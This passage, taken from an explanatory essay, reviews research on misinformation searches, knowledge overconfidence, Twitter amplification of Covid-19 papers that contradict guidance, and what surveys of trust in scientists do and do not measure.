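The researchers recorded some participants' searches and the results. The harm was concentrated among people whose results included low-quality sources. These sources often appeared because people had copied words from the article into their search. When they searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77 per cent of searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21 per cent when they used other words. A false story often has distinctive wording that only its supporters repeat, so searching for that wording finds several sites that seem to confirm the story but may only have copied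 one another.

The experiments don't show that people should never look things up, because they tested single news stories, often within two days of publication, before fact-checkers had written much about them. It is easier to look up whether vaccines cause autism, a question scientists have studied for decades. The results also suggest that searching for the question in neutral words works better than searching for the headline.

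To benefit from their own research, people also need to know how much they understand. For *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (2022), Nicholas Light and colleagues asked thousands of Americans about seven subjects on which scientists largely agree, including vaccination, nuclear power, homeopathy and evolution. People rated their understanding of a subject, then took a true-or-false test of general scientific knowledge. Overall, those who opposed the consensus most strongly had the lowest test scores but rated their understanding the highest. The pattern was weaker on politically divisive subjects such as climate change.

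In another of their studies, participants could bet money on scoring above average on the test. Strong opponents of the consensus tended to win less, which suggests that they really believed they knew more. So for many of these people, feeling certain was a poor reason to overrule the experts.

The studies are correlational, so they can't show that overconfidence causes people to reject a consensus. Someone might reject it for religious or political reasons and then come to feel well informed by reading arguments for their side. The results also don't apply to every critic. For example, the physicists who said Covid-19 was airborne would have passed the test easily.

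### Covid-19 papers on Twitter

People who look for science on social media may see an unrepresentative selection. For *Here's Your Evidence* (2024), Efstratiou, Efstratiou and colleagues collected about 25,300 Covid-19 papers from two online archives and 1.24 million tweets that mentioned them. On subjects such as vaccines and masks, they compared two percentages:

- the share of papers taking a side whose conclusions went against official guidance
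- the share of tweets about such papers that took the side against official guidance.

If the tweets had matched the research, the share of tweets that went against the guidance would have been about the same as the share of papers that did. Instead, it was 2 to 10 times as large, depending on the subject. For example, if 5 per cent of the papers on a subject went against the guidance and the share of tweets was six times as large, 30 per cent of the tweets went against it. Most of the tweets still supported the guidance overall, but a reader might have thought scientists were much more divided than they were.

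Papers whose conclusions went against official guidance were 69 per cent more likely to attract more mentions than papers that supported it. Some users quoted only the findings that suited them, sometimes against the advice of the scientists who had written the paper. These people disagreed with the guidance, but nearly all of them still appealed to science and wanted a scientific paper that supported their view.

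Counting papers is an imperfect way to measure what scientists think, and the archives held preprints, which were posted before journals had reviewed them. Efstratiou and colleagues got similar results when they included only papers that later passed peer review. Their study measured what people posted, not what readers came to believe. A surprising paper may deserve more discussion than the tenth paper to confirm a known result, so some imbalance would be normal even among careful readers.

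### What surveys of trust measure

Most people say they trust scientists, despite frequent headlines about a crisis of trust in science. The largest study of this kind, by Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues (2025), surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries in 2022 and 2023. The average score was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, based on 12 questions about how competent, honest, well-meaning and open to other views scientists are. No country had a low average. But opinions differed between these qualities, which a single figure for "trust" doesn't show. Although 78 per cent thought most scientists were qualified to do important research, only 57 per cent thought most were honest and 42 per cent thought they paid attention to other people's views.

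In the United States, trust in scientists fell during the pandemic and has not recovered. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, report an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults in which 77 per cent had at least "a fair amount" of confidence that scientists act for the public's good, down from 87 per cent in April 2020. Republicans account for most of the fall. The share of Republicans with that much confidence dropped by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and was 65 per cent in the latest survey, compared with 90 per cent of Democrats.

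Survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues (2026) surveyed 7,066 Americans at about the same time as Pew for *U.S. public attitudes on public engagement with scientists*, and 51 per cent agreed that scientists act in the best interests of the public. That is 26 points lower than Pew's figure on nearly the same subject. Someone with no strong opinion might tell Pew that she has "a fair amount" of confidence but not agree with a flat statement. Comparing one organisation's results over time is therefore safer than comparing different surveys.

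*Battle for Reality* (Highfield, 2026) reports that in a British survey published in January 2026, 82 per cent of people thought scientists make a valuable contribution to society. But the share who thought the scientific information they hear is generally true fell from 50 per cent in 2019 to 40 per cent in 2025. People can value scientists and still doubt what they hear about science, because they hear it mostly from journalists, politicians and social media. Highfield also reports that across 140 countries, the share of people with at least some trust in science fell from 80 per cent in 2020 to 72 per cent in the latest survey by Wellcome, a British research charity. The 2020 figure may have been unusually high, since the share was 77 per cent in 2018.

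None of these surveys measures whether people trust the right claims. Pew's question is mainly about scientists' motives, and a scientist can mean well and be wrong. Suppose that 70 of 100 scientific claims in the news are sound. Nora believes 90 per cent of the sound claims and 90 per cent of the unsound ones, so she accepts 63 sound claims and 27 unsound ones. Tom believes 80 per cent of the sound claims and 20 per cent of the unsound ones, so he accepts 56 sound claims and 6 unsound ones. Nora would probably report more trust in science, but she judges 66 of the 100 claims correctly, while Tom judges 80 correctly.

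Falling trust could therefore mean that people have become more like Tom, or that they have started rejecting sound and unsound claims alike. The surveys can't show which, but vaccination rates and experiments that include both true and false claims can help.

Most Americans seem to distinguish between trusting science as a source of knowledge and using it to decide everything. In Mackey and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent agreed that science is society's best way of producing reliable knowledge, but only 29 per cent thought it should set society's goals. Just 22 per cent thought it was immoral to be sceptical of a claim backed by scientific consensus.
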